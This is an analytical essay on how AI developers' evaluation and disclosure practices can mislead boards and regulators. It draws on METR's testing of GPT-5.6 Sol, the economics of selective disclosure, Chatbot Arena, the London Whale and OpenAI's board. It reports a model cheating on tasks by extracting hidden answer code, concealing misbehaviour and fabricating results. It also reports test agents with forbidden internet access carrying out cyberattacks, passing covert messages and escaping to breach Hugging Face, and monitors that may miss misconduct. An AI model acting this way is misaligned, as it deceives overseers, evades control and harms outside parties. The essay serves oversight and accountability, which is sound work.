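In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

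METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the result under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A simplified example shows why the rule for scoring cheating matters. A model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 40% of the time, fails honestly 30% of the time and cheats 30% of the time. If each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor, the time horizon is about 10 hours when cheating counts as failure, 24 hours when testers discard those runs and 91 hours when cheating counts as success. The last two figures are extrapolations, because they are longer than any task in the test.

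METR did not consider any of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement. Under the standard rule, Sol looked roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer. But that rule gives a model no credit for a task it cheats on, even if it could have done the task properly. A developer could therefore raise a model's time horizon by reducing cheating, without making the model more capable.

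The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what an overseer wants to know. A company deciding whether to give Sol a job should probably count cheating as failure, because a forged result is worse than no result. The choice is harder for someone worried about the most the model could do. Counting cheating as success credits the model for exploiting flaws that may not exist elsewhere, but discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

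METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. This approach is reasonable for a model that continues the trend, but it would be poor at detecting a sudden jump in capabilities.

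METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had told METR about the incidents. METR thought this meant the company would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that there had been cheating and fabricated research results. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Telling real improvement from better concealment would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

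### Strong scores without an explanation

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman made a broader criticism in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had concluded from dangerous-capability tests that their models were safe enough. He argued that the companies usually did not explain why the results supported that conclusion, even when the models scored highly on the tests.

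OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI called the fourth nearly saturated. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't say what test result would show that they had reached that point. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. The model's hacking results were low enough to suggest safety, but Google DeepMind gave no threshold for those either.

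Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might have dangerous biological capabilities. But Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous even if it was weaker than Opus 4. On a set of three hacking exercises, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of them.

Stein-Perlman also criticised the companies' elicitation. Companies sometimes tested models without important tools, or recorded a failure when the model gave up early or formatted its answer wrongly. Users can often fix such problems, so the scores understated what the models could do.

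| Test | Company's first score | Later or outside score |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, when other researchers improved elicitation |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | About 0.15 | About 0.72, after allowing several attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6, AI research tasks | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) |

Anthropic said its scores on the AI research tasks were not directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation may not explain the whole difference.

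Repeated attempts raise a test score, just as they make a rare failure more likely. A model that succeeds on 15% of single attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Which figure is the right one depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone writing software can run each version and keep the one that works, but a person following a laboratory procedure may have to spend weeks on each attempt before learning that it failed.

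Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, even after its score rose to 100%. Meta's conclusion was right, but its low score did not support it. Stein-Perlman chose his examples because they showed poor elicitation, and he acknowledged that public information did not allow a systematic comparison. The examples therefore show that scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens.

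### What developers explain better in 2026

Anthropic addressed part of the criticism in its 2026 reports. In 2025, the company had declared a biology test saturated for Sonnet 3.7 and no longer valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, it then reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on the same test without mentioning the problem. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed which tests had saturated and that the model had exceeded a rule-out threshold. METR could identify the survey as the weak point partly because Anthropic had published so much about it.

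Anthropic's August report gives a clearer idea of what would change the company's mind, including a specific threshold that readers can dispute. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on the August document, describes CoBench, a test in which models diagnose the causes of past technical problems at Anthropic. The company thinks a model scoring 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

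They also need to know which problems the test includes. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so 62.8% is not the share of all Anthropic's past problems that Model 2 can diagnose. If that filter had removed half of the original problems and Model 2 could solve all the removed ones, its score on the full set would be about 81%. The threshold for replacing staff would also have to be higher on the full set.

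The August report also comes closer to addressing METR's point about partial automation. Anthropic now checks whether AI has doubled the pace of its research progress, and treats a doubling as an early warning. According to a report on the trading site Webull, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests were saturating.

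The February argument is much weaker now. Zvi reports that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers now say AI could replace junior employees within several months. The August verdict depends instead on the claim that AI can't fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research staff. An overseer who read only that the model was below the threshold in both reports would not know that the easier February argument had weakened.

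Words such as "low" remain vague. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity reading of the report, says the rating for automated research stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. However, Anthropic's overall rating in February was "very low", two pages after it had called the risk "low for the time being". Zvi doubts that anyone has strict definitions of these levels, and without them readers can't be sure how much a change in wording means.

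Some conclusions still depend on comparison with another model. In May 2026, Anthropic based its overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.8 on the finding that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. This is more convincing than the 2025 argument about Sonnet 4 if Anthropic has properly assessed the stronger model and found its risk acceptable. Any mistake in that assessment also affects the conclusion about the weaker model.

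In at least one case, outside testers now get more help with elicitation. For its work on Sol, METR received the model's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version and a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software for outside assessors. Most of the other improvements are Anthropic's, so they are weak evidence of progress elsewhere in the industry.

### When the developer's own models do the grading

As AI models approach the maximum scores on public tests, more of the evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from the developers. Much of this evidence is records too numerous for people to read, so AI models often grade them.

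For a January report on the economic effects of AI, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude about anonymised transcripts to measure how successfully Claude had completed tasks. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

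A grader can make two kinds of mistake, and both affect the result:

measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If the same grader rated both months consistently, the February figure is a useful check. A grader that wrongly credited Claude with leading 10% of the work that people led would have reported at least about 10% in February, so a constant rate of false positives can't explain the rise to 26%. But if the grader recognised only half of the work that Claude led, the true share in August would be about 52%. The comparison also fails if Anthropic changed the grader, or if newer models describe their contributions more confidently.

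Missed cases matter most when the model is looking for something rare and dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen the conversations that its broken filters had missed. Suppose a screening model catches 90% of malicious conversations. If ten unrelated people each had one such conversation, it would almost certainly catch at least one, but if one person had all ten and disguised them in the same way, it could easily miss them all.

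Anthropic has the same problem when it monitors how its models behave inside the company. Zvi describes a process in which Claude models flag suspicious actions and a second stage filters out false alarms before people review about 50 cases a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two categories of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Repeated misconduct will probably still be found if these losses are random, but people may never see a type of misconduct that the filter consistently discards.

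Graders from other companies can reduce the risk that a model favours its own developer, as in the Petri comparison of Mythos Preview. They may still share blind spots, since developers train their models on similar material. People can also recheck a random sample of a grader's ratings. If they find no mistakes in 300 negative ratings, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the grader's negative ratings are wrong. Across 133 million conversations, though, an error rate just under 1% would still mean more than a million missed cases.

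Another check is to attack the system, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring. It found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. Anthropic also included a review by Claude in its August report. According to Zvi, Claude warned that the company's alignment tests could lose value because developers know what the tests will measure. So a model can criticise its developer's case, but Claude's approval of the rest of the report is weak evidence because Anthropic trained it.

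Zvi doubts the monitoring mainly because it missed the cyberattacks Anthropic's models carried out during internal tests. The models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

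## How choosing what to disclose produces a favourable picture

Anthropic published those test runs. Another developer might not have, and an overseer who read its next system card would have had no reason to ask about them. Developers choose much of what they publish, so a report can give too favourable a picture even if every figure in it is correct.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal almost everything they know about their products, even if no law requires it.

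To apply the argument to AI, suppose each developer's model has a safety level between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The developer knows the level, can prove it at no cost, and wants overseers to think it is as high as possible. The developer may stay silent but can't lie.

If every developer stayed silent, an overseer would value each model at the average, 0.5. Every developer with a model above 0.5 would then do better by publishing. Once they publish, the models still silent lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. Now developers with models above 0.25 gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.125. After ten rounds, only models below 0.001 are still silent. The process stops when the overseer values a silent model at 0, and by then only a developer with the worst possible model has no reason to publish.

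Economists call this unravelling. It can happen in practice without the rounds, because if overseers assume the worst about any silent developer, every developer with something better to show will publish it.

The result depends on four conditions. Publishing itself must have no downside for the developer, and overseers must be able to verify what they read, know that the evidence exists, and be sceptical of silence. In AI, often none of these conditions is fully met. Publication can expose trade secrets or help attackers. Laws against misleading statements discourage lies, but an overseer who can't rerun a test still has to trust the reported figure. The last two conditions are less obvious and probably matter more.

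### When the developer may have no results

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that everyone knows the evidence exists. A developer that withholds a bad result can then pass for one that never ran the test, because a developer without results cannot prove that it has none.

Suppose a developer holds test results with probability p, and overseers value a silent developer's model at t. A developer with results publishes them if its model is above t and stays silent if it is below. The overseers are right on average only if t equals the average level of all the silent models. Some of these are untested, with an average of 1/2, and the others have results below t, with an average of t/2:

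t = [(1 − p)·1/2 + p·t·t/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

Rearranging gives:

p·t²/2 + (1 − p)·t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Developers with results (p) | Value of silence (t) | Share of all developers hiding a bad result | Share of silent developers hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
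| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

If half of developers have test results, those whose models score below 0.41 withhold them. If 90% have results, only those with scores below 0.24 do. A law that makes developers run tests therefore narrows the range of scores that they benefit from withholding, even if it doesn't make them publish anything. When everyone has results and everyone knows it, p is 1 and the unravelling result holds again.

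The third column shows that as testing spreads, the share of developers hiding a bad result first rises, to a peak of 25%, because more of them have a bad result to hide. The benefit of wider testing is that silence becomes much stronger evidence of a bad result. When 50% of developers test, most of the silent ones have not tested, but when 99% test, nine out of ten silent developers are hiding a bad result.

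In this model, overseers are right on average but wrong about both groups. Developers hiding a bad result have AI systems at t/2 on average, half the level that overseers assume. Honest developers that have not tested have AI systems at 0.5 on average and get less credit than they deserve.

The low rate at which Chinese developers publish safety test results is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them test. If few do, the lack of a published result is weak evidence about any particular model. If overseers knew that every model had been tested, the lack of a published result would be much stronger evidence that a model had done badly.

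A law that forces developers to publish their results but not to run tests can discourage testing. Overseers would know that a silent developer had no results, and would value its model at 0.5. A developer that tested would also get 0.5 on average, so if testing costs anything, it would do better not to test. Voluntary publication gives developers a reason to test, because they can publish good results and hide bad ones. With p at 50%, a developer with results has an expected valuation of about 0.59, compared with 0.41 for one without. Regulators who want to require publication should therefore require testing too.

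### Whether readers are sceptical enough

The argument so far assumes that overseers draw the right inference from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked the players what they believed about each other.

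Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. So senders seem to have withheld bad news partly because they correctly expected that many receivers would not be sceptical enough.

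Receivers can keep overestimating the numbers that senders don't disclose. In a simple example, a sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and earns more when the receiver guesses high, while the receiver earns more for an accurate guess. If receivers guessed 1 whenever the sender stayed silent, every sender with a higher number would gain by disclosing it. But if receivers guess 2.5, which may seem cautious because it is below the overall average of 3, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. The hidden numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high on average, and they find out only if someone shows them those numbers.

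Overseers rarely get that feedback. A withheld safety result usually stays withheld, and a model with a hidden weakness may go years without a visible accident. But regulators have more experience than participants in an experiment and can ask questions. The experiment is good evidence that people can be too trusting when information is withheld, but it doesn't measure how much regulators or boards misjudge such omissions.

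### The best of many results

A developer usually has dozens of test results, and overseers may not know how many tests it ran. If the developer publishes only its best results, those scores are partly due to luck.

Suppose a developer builds several equally good variants of a model and tests each once. The scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best score will be too high by the following amounts.

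| Variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 27 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points |

The first few variants add most of the excess, so a developer can mislead people, and easily mislead itself, without running hundreds of tests. The excess is easy to correct by testing the winning variant again, because the expected excess in a fresh test is zero.

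Variants usually differ in quality too, so selection does some good. If true quality also has a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten scores will be about 6.5 points above average. Half of that is luck, but the other half is a real improvement that customers will get.

Choosing among tests of a single model has a similar effect. Suppose a model's safety has not changed, and each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck. At least one of the tests will show one about 40% of the time. If the developer reports only that test, the overseer will see what looks like solid evidence of progress. The same result would be far more convincing if the developer had planned only one test and said so beforehand.

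### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Some companies could enter many unreleased variants under hidden names without having to publish all the scores. In data from January to March 2025, the team counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

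The team then ran its own experiment, entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points between identical copies about a quarter of the time. But a company that can publish the higher of two such scores will gain about 6 points on average from chance alone. The 38-point gap in the other pair is harder to attribute to chance, so voters probably preferred one variant.

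Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. In 2025 it had helped test nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and employed several of the paper's researchers. By Arena's own analysis, selection adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the effect fades to zero as new users vote.

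Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the gain at about 100 points for ten variants. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. The paper also gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure because more variants should produce a larger gain.

Most of the disagreement is about the spread of the scores. The best of 50 equally good variants will score about 2.25 standard deviations above their true level, so Arena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5. The margins in the experiment imply about 11, which would give a gain of roughly 24 points. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65. Noise in the votes is far smaller than that, so the variants would have to differ greatly in quality, and most of the gain would then be real. Arena is therefore right that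 the 100-point figure doesn't measure luck, but its 11-point figure may be too low for a model with few votes.

Arena also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the other scores should stay hidden. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, made this objection to Arena's first reply. The unpublished scores would have shown outsiders how well a company's models usually do.

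Fresh votes remove luck from a score, but not the effect of tuning a model to voters' tastes. Testing private variants also gives a company users' prompts, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

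If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes would reduce the effect of luck, but a developer could avoid the rule by testing exactly ten variants and still get about two thirds of the gain from testing fifty. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

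Chatbot Arena measures users' preferences, not safety, but the same arithmetic would apply if a developer tried 27 versions of a safeguard and reported the attack success rate for only the best one.

### Choosing the comparison

Developers also choose how to run a test and what to compare the result with. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* collects examples up to mid-2024, including the launch of GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that the model scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test when it was allowed to reason step by step. The competing models' scores came from tests without that technique, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. The caption disclosed how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o but did not make clear that the other models had been tested differently.

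Such choices do not always lead to a false conclusion. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus's scores with those of the original GPT-4 instead of a newer, stronger version. Chan, who had used the models, still thought Claude 3 Opus was slightly better than any version of GPT-4 at the time.

Chan's example about biological weapons matters more for safety. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people with five stages of planning an attack, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. Experts with access to the model did better at all five stages, and students did better at three. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect after treating the stages as five separate tests and applying a correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task and that their combined effect was significant.

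Suppose experts improve at each stage by an amount that luck would produce 13% of the time. No single stage is significant at the usual 5% level, let alone the corrected 1% level. If the stages are independent, though, luck would produce a combined improvement this large less than 0.1% of the time. If people who do well at one stage also tend to do well at the others, with a correlation of 0.5, luck would produce it about 5% of the time. Whether the combined improvement is significant therefore depends on the correlation between stages, which a one-line summary leaves out.

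The correction sets a stricter threshold, which is a standard precaution against false positives. This is cautious in a drug trial, where a false positive means claiming that a useless drug works. In a test of dangerous ability, it makes it easier to report that a model gives no help, and reporting that wrongly may be the more harmful mistake.

### What developers publish and omit

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of disclosure and covers far more than safety. It scored 13 AI companies on 100 items of information, from the sources of training data to a model's effects after release. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

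The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to update the original criteria. The group of companies also changed, and some newcomers scored badly. Some backsliding was real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

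Companies usually published tests of both capabilities and risks, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model scored well because the answers were in its training data.

How people use the models and what happens as a result were among the topics the companies disclosed least about. Boards and regulators therefore often get failure rates without learning how widely the models are used or how much harm the failures do. One innocent explanation is that developers have to run tests before a launch anyway, while usage figures are commercially valuable.

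Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle of the ranking. If unravelling worked well, companies in that position would keep disclosing more to distinguish themselves from those below. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did better, and scored around five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources used to build a model, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Business customers may ask harder questions before they buy, which would fit the theory, but the index doesn't test this explanation.

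A high score means a company discloses a lot, not that its models are safe. Effort also affects the scores, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better. Wan and colleagues had to compile the information for six companies, including Anthropic.

Developers of popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also often publish documentation with little useful information about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, a short document describing the model, and 75.2% had dedicated safety fields. But the safety sections often gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", and described no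 tests or observed failures. More popular models did not have better documentation, so users don't seem to reward developers for disclosing more.

Companies also publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These could limit selective disclosure by settling in advance what a company will test and report. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median is low even by the industry's own standards, since a company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

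Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Suppose the file company promises to report any "severe" increase in wrongful deletions. If they then rise by 60%, its managers can decide after seeing the figure that 60% isn't severe. A promise to report any rise above 20% would remove that choice.

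Companies also weakened some commitments when they revised their frameworks. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

These ratings measure only what companies promise in writing, and a company may do much more than that. The criteria build on an earlier proposal by Campos and others, several of whom also worked on the ratings, so another group might have weighted them differently. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since it was rated.

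### Withholding for security or for appearance

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, but a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing result can give the same reasons. A full account of a biology test could teach someone how to make a weapon, and details of a successful cyberattack could help criminals until somebody fixes the flaw. Training data and compute can be trade secrets.

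The motive for withholding is hard to observe, but an overseer can ask whether the decision depends on the result. Withholding the prompts from a biology test reveals nothing about the result if the company never publishes them, but it reveals more if the company decides case by case, even if its security concerns are sincere. In the unravelling example, suppose that publishing does every developer harm equal to 0.1. If everyone below 0.2 stays silent, overseers value each silent model at the average of that group, 0.1. A developer above 0.2 gets more than that by publishing, even after subtracting the harm, while one below 0.2 would get less. Only developers with good results therefore publish, even though the harm is real and the same for everyone.

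How much the company withholds also matters. Security may justify removing the prompts, the laboratory steps or the attack code. It less often justifies removing the score, and almost never the fact that the company ran a test. Anthropic has committed to disclosing that each redaction exists, so an overseer can see where to ask questions. A fixed list of items to report, such as the STREAM reporting standard, also helps, because omissions leave visible gaps. For instance, the sample card that Dhar and colleagues filled in for the small open model OLMo-2 shows a safety score of 80.6 but a blank field for third-party risk assessment.

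Some omissions are hard to explain by security. Knowing AI21 Labs' carbon emissions probably wouldn't help an attacker, nor would a percentage for the overlap between training data and tests. But these companies may have reasons other than protecting their image. Competitors can infer costs from energy figures, overlap is laborious to measure, and disclosing information about training data can be risky for a company facing copyright claims.

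A reviewer with confidential access to all the results can check whether a developer tends to withhold the unfavourable ones. Suppose a developer ran 20 tests, of which 10 showed improvement and 10 showed decline, and withheld six results. If it chose those six without regard to whether they were favourable, the chance that all six would be declines is about 1 in 185. A reviewer who found that all six were declines should want a convincing explanation.

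A developer may have a good reason to withhold bad results, because in tests of dangerous abilities they are often the sensitive ones. If a model breaks into a system, the record of how it did so may give an attacker working instructions, whereas a failed attempt is of little use to them. The developer could still publish how many attempts succeeded, share the instructions only with the people who must fix the flaw, and release the rest once they have fixed it.

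## What reaches boards and regulators, and what the law requires

A bad result can also fail to reach a board without anyone deciding to hide it. There are usually several people between the engineer who sees a failure and the directors who are accountable for it, and each has to judge whether it is worth passing on.

Suppose an engineer at the file company notices that the agent has started getting into locked folders. Her warning goes to her team leader, who reports weekly to the head of safety, who reports monthly to the executives, who brief the board every quarter. If the warning has an 80% chance of being passed on at each of these four steps, the board has only a 41% chance of hearing it. Waiting for the weekly, monthly and quarterly reports also adds about nine weeks on average. If the engineer also had an 80% chance of writing directly to a director, whatever happened to her other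 report, the board's chance of hearing the warning would rise to 88%.

A regulator usually depends on the same chain, because the executives decide what to send.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, made the trades in London. Rivals called one of its traders the London Whale because his trades were large enough to move the market. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*.

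The unit's best-known risk indicator was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012, the unit's VaR rose above its limit of $95 million and helped push the whole bank over its own limit. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. Later that month, the bank switched the unit to a new VaR model, which cut the unit's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The breach ended, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

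The portfolio's net size tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In April, the bank told investors that the unit's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million, without mentioning the new model. In May, it went back to the old model and changed the figure to $129 million.

JPMorgan's own investigators found that employees ran the new model by copying numbers between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have divided by their average. The sum is twice the average, so this error alone halved the formula's result.

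But even the old model would have given too little warning. If daily gains and losses were independent and followed a bell curve, a daily VaR of $129 million would mean about a 5% chance of losing more than $1 billion in a quarter. The portfolio lost about $4.4 billion in the second quarter of 2012.

The bank also had a more useful measure, an estimate of what the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions. In February it came to $6.3 billion. One of the unit's risk managers wrote that the results looked like "garbage". From January to April, the unit also breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times.

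In late January or early February, JPMorgan stopped sending the unit's daily profit-and-loss report to the regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). According to Financial Advisor, the OCC's head examiner at the bank told Senate investigators that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, thought the report gave the OCC too much information. The bank also gave a data breach as a reason for limiting what it sent.

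The OCC also missed warnings in the information it still had. The subcommittee criticised it for failing to question the new model, investigate repeated breaches of risk limits, or notice that some monthly reports had stopped arriving. The missing reports should have made the OCC more suspicious.

On 16 March, the trader Bruno Iksil told a colleague in a recorded call that there was "no hope". Four weeks later, Dimon dismissed press reports about the trades as a "complete tempest in a teapot". The bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion on 10 May, 55 days after Iksil's call.

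US rules require a listed company's managers to assess every quarter whether its disclosure controls work. These controls are the procedures that get important information to the people who report to investors. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, JPMorgan stated in its report of 10 May that its controls had been effective at the end of the quarter. The SEC later found that senior managers had not adequately told the board's audit committee what they were learning about problems in the unit. JPMorgan admitted wrongdoing and paid the SEC $200 million in 2013.

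Fortune (2013) reported that the losses appeared to come as a complete surprise to the board. A review by the bank's directors found that managers had not alerted the board's risk committee to the portfolio's problems in time.

In the London Whale case, an indicator was faulty, a report was withheld, and the unit recorded its positions at false prices that made the losses look smaller. A better VaR model would not have restored the missing report or corrected the prices. But the directors could simply have asked whether the VaR had fallen because the traders held less risk or because the bank had changed how it calculated the number.

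### What OpenAI's directors knew

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

One of them, Helen Toner, gave her reasons in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. As a result, she said, directors could hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

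Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that OpenAI was disappointed that Toner continued to revisit the matter. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That conclusion does not settle Toner's claim, because directors who had received wrong information about safety could dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trusted him, without thinking that any product was unsafe.

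According to a 2025 article by Keach Hagey in *The Wall Street Journal*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that an internal safety body had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before its release without that body's approval. A director learned this from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

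Toner testified under oath in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the company routinely left directors uninformed about major developments, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that jurors also heard from Tasha McCauley, another former director. On one day of the trial, a former safety employee, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

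This testimony makes it more plausible that the board was poorly informed, but it is less helpful for judging whether particular safety statements were false. Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how his lawyers used testimony from Toner and two former executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, to attack Altman's credibility. Altman testified that Musk himself had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

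Hagey's example is the most useful for other boards. A director usually can't check whether a model is safe, but when told that a committee approved it, the director can ask for the record. Toner did this without any technical access to the model.

### Early warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the agents could do. In August, it published a technical report from which readers can trace how the warnings moved through the company.

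| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplies them with software |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using this message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
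| 5 July | After Artifactory fails, responders find signs of a takeover with administrator rights and shut it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells Artifactory's developer about the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the incident affected its data |
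| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
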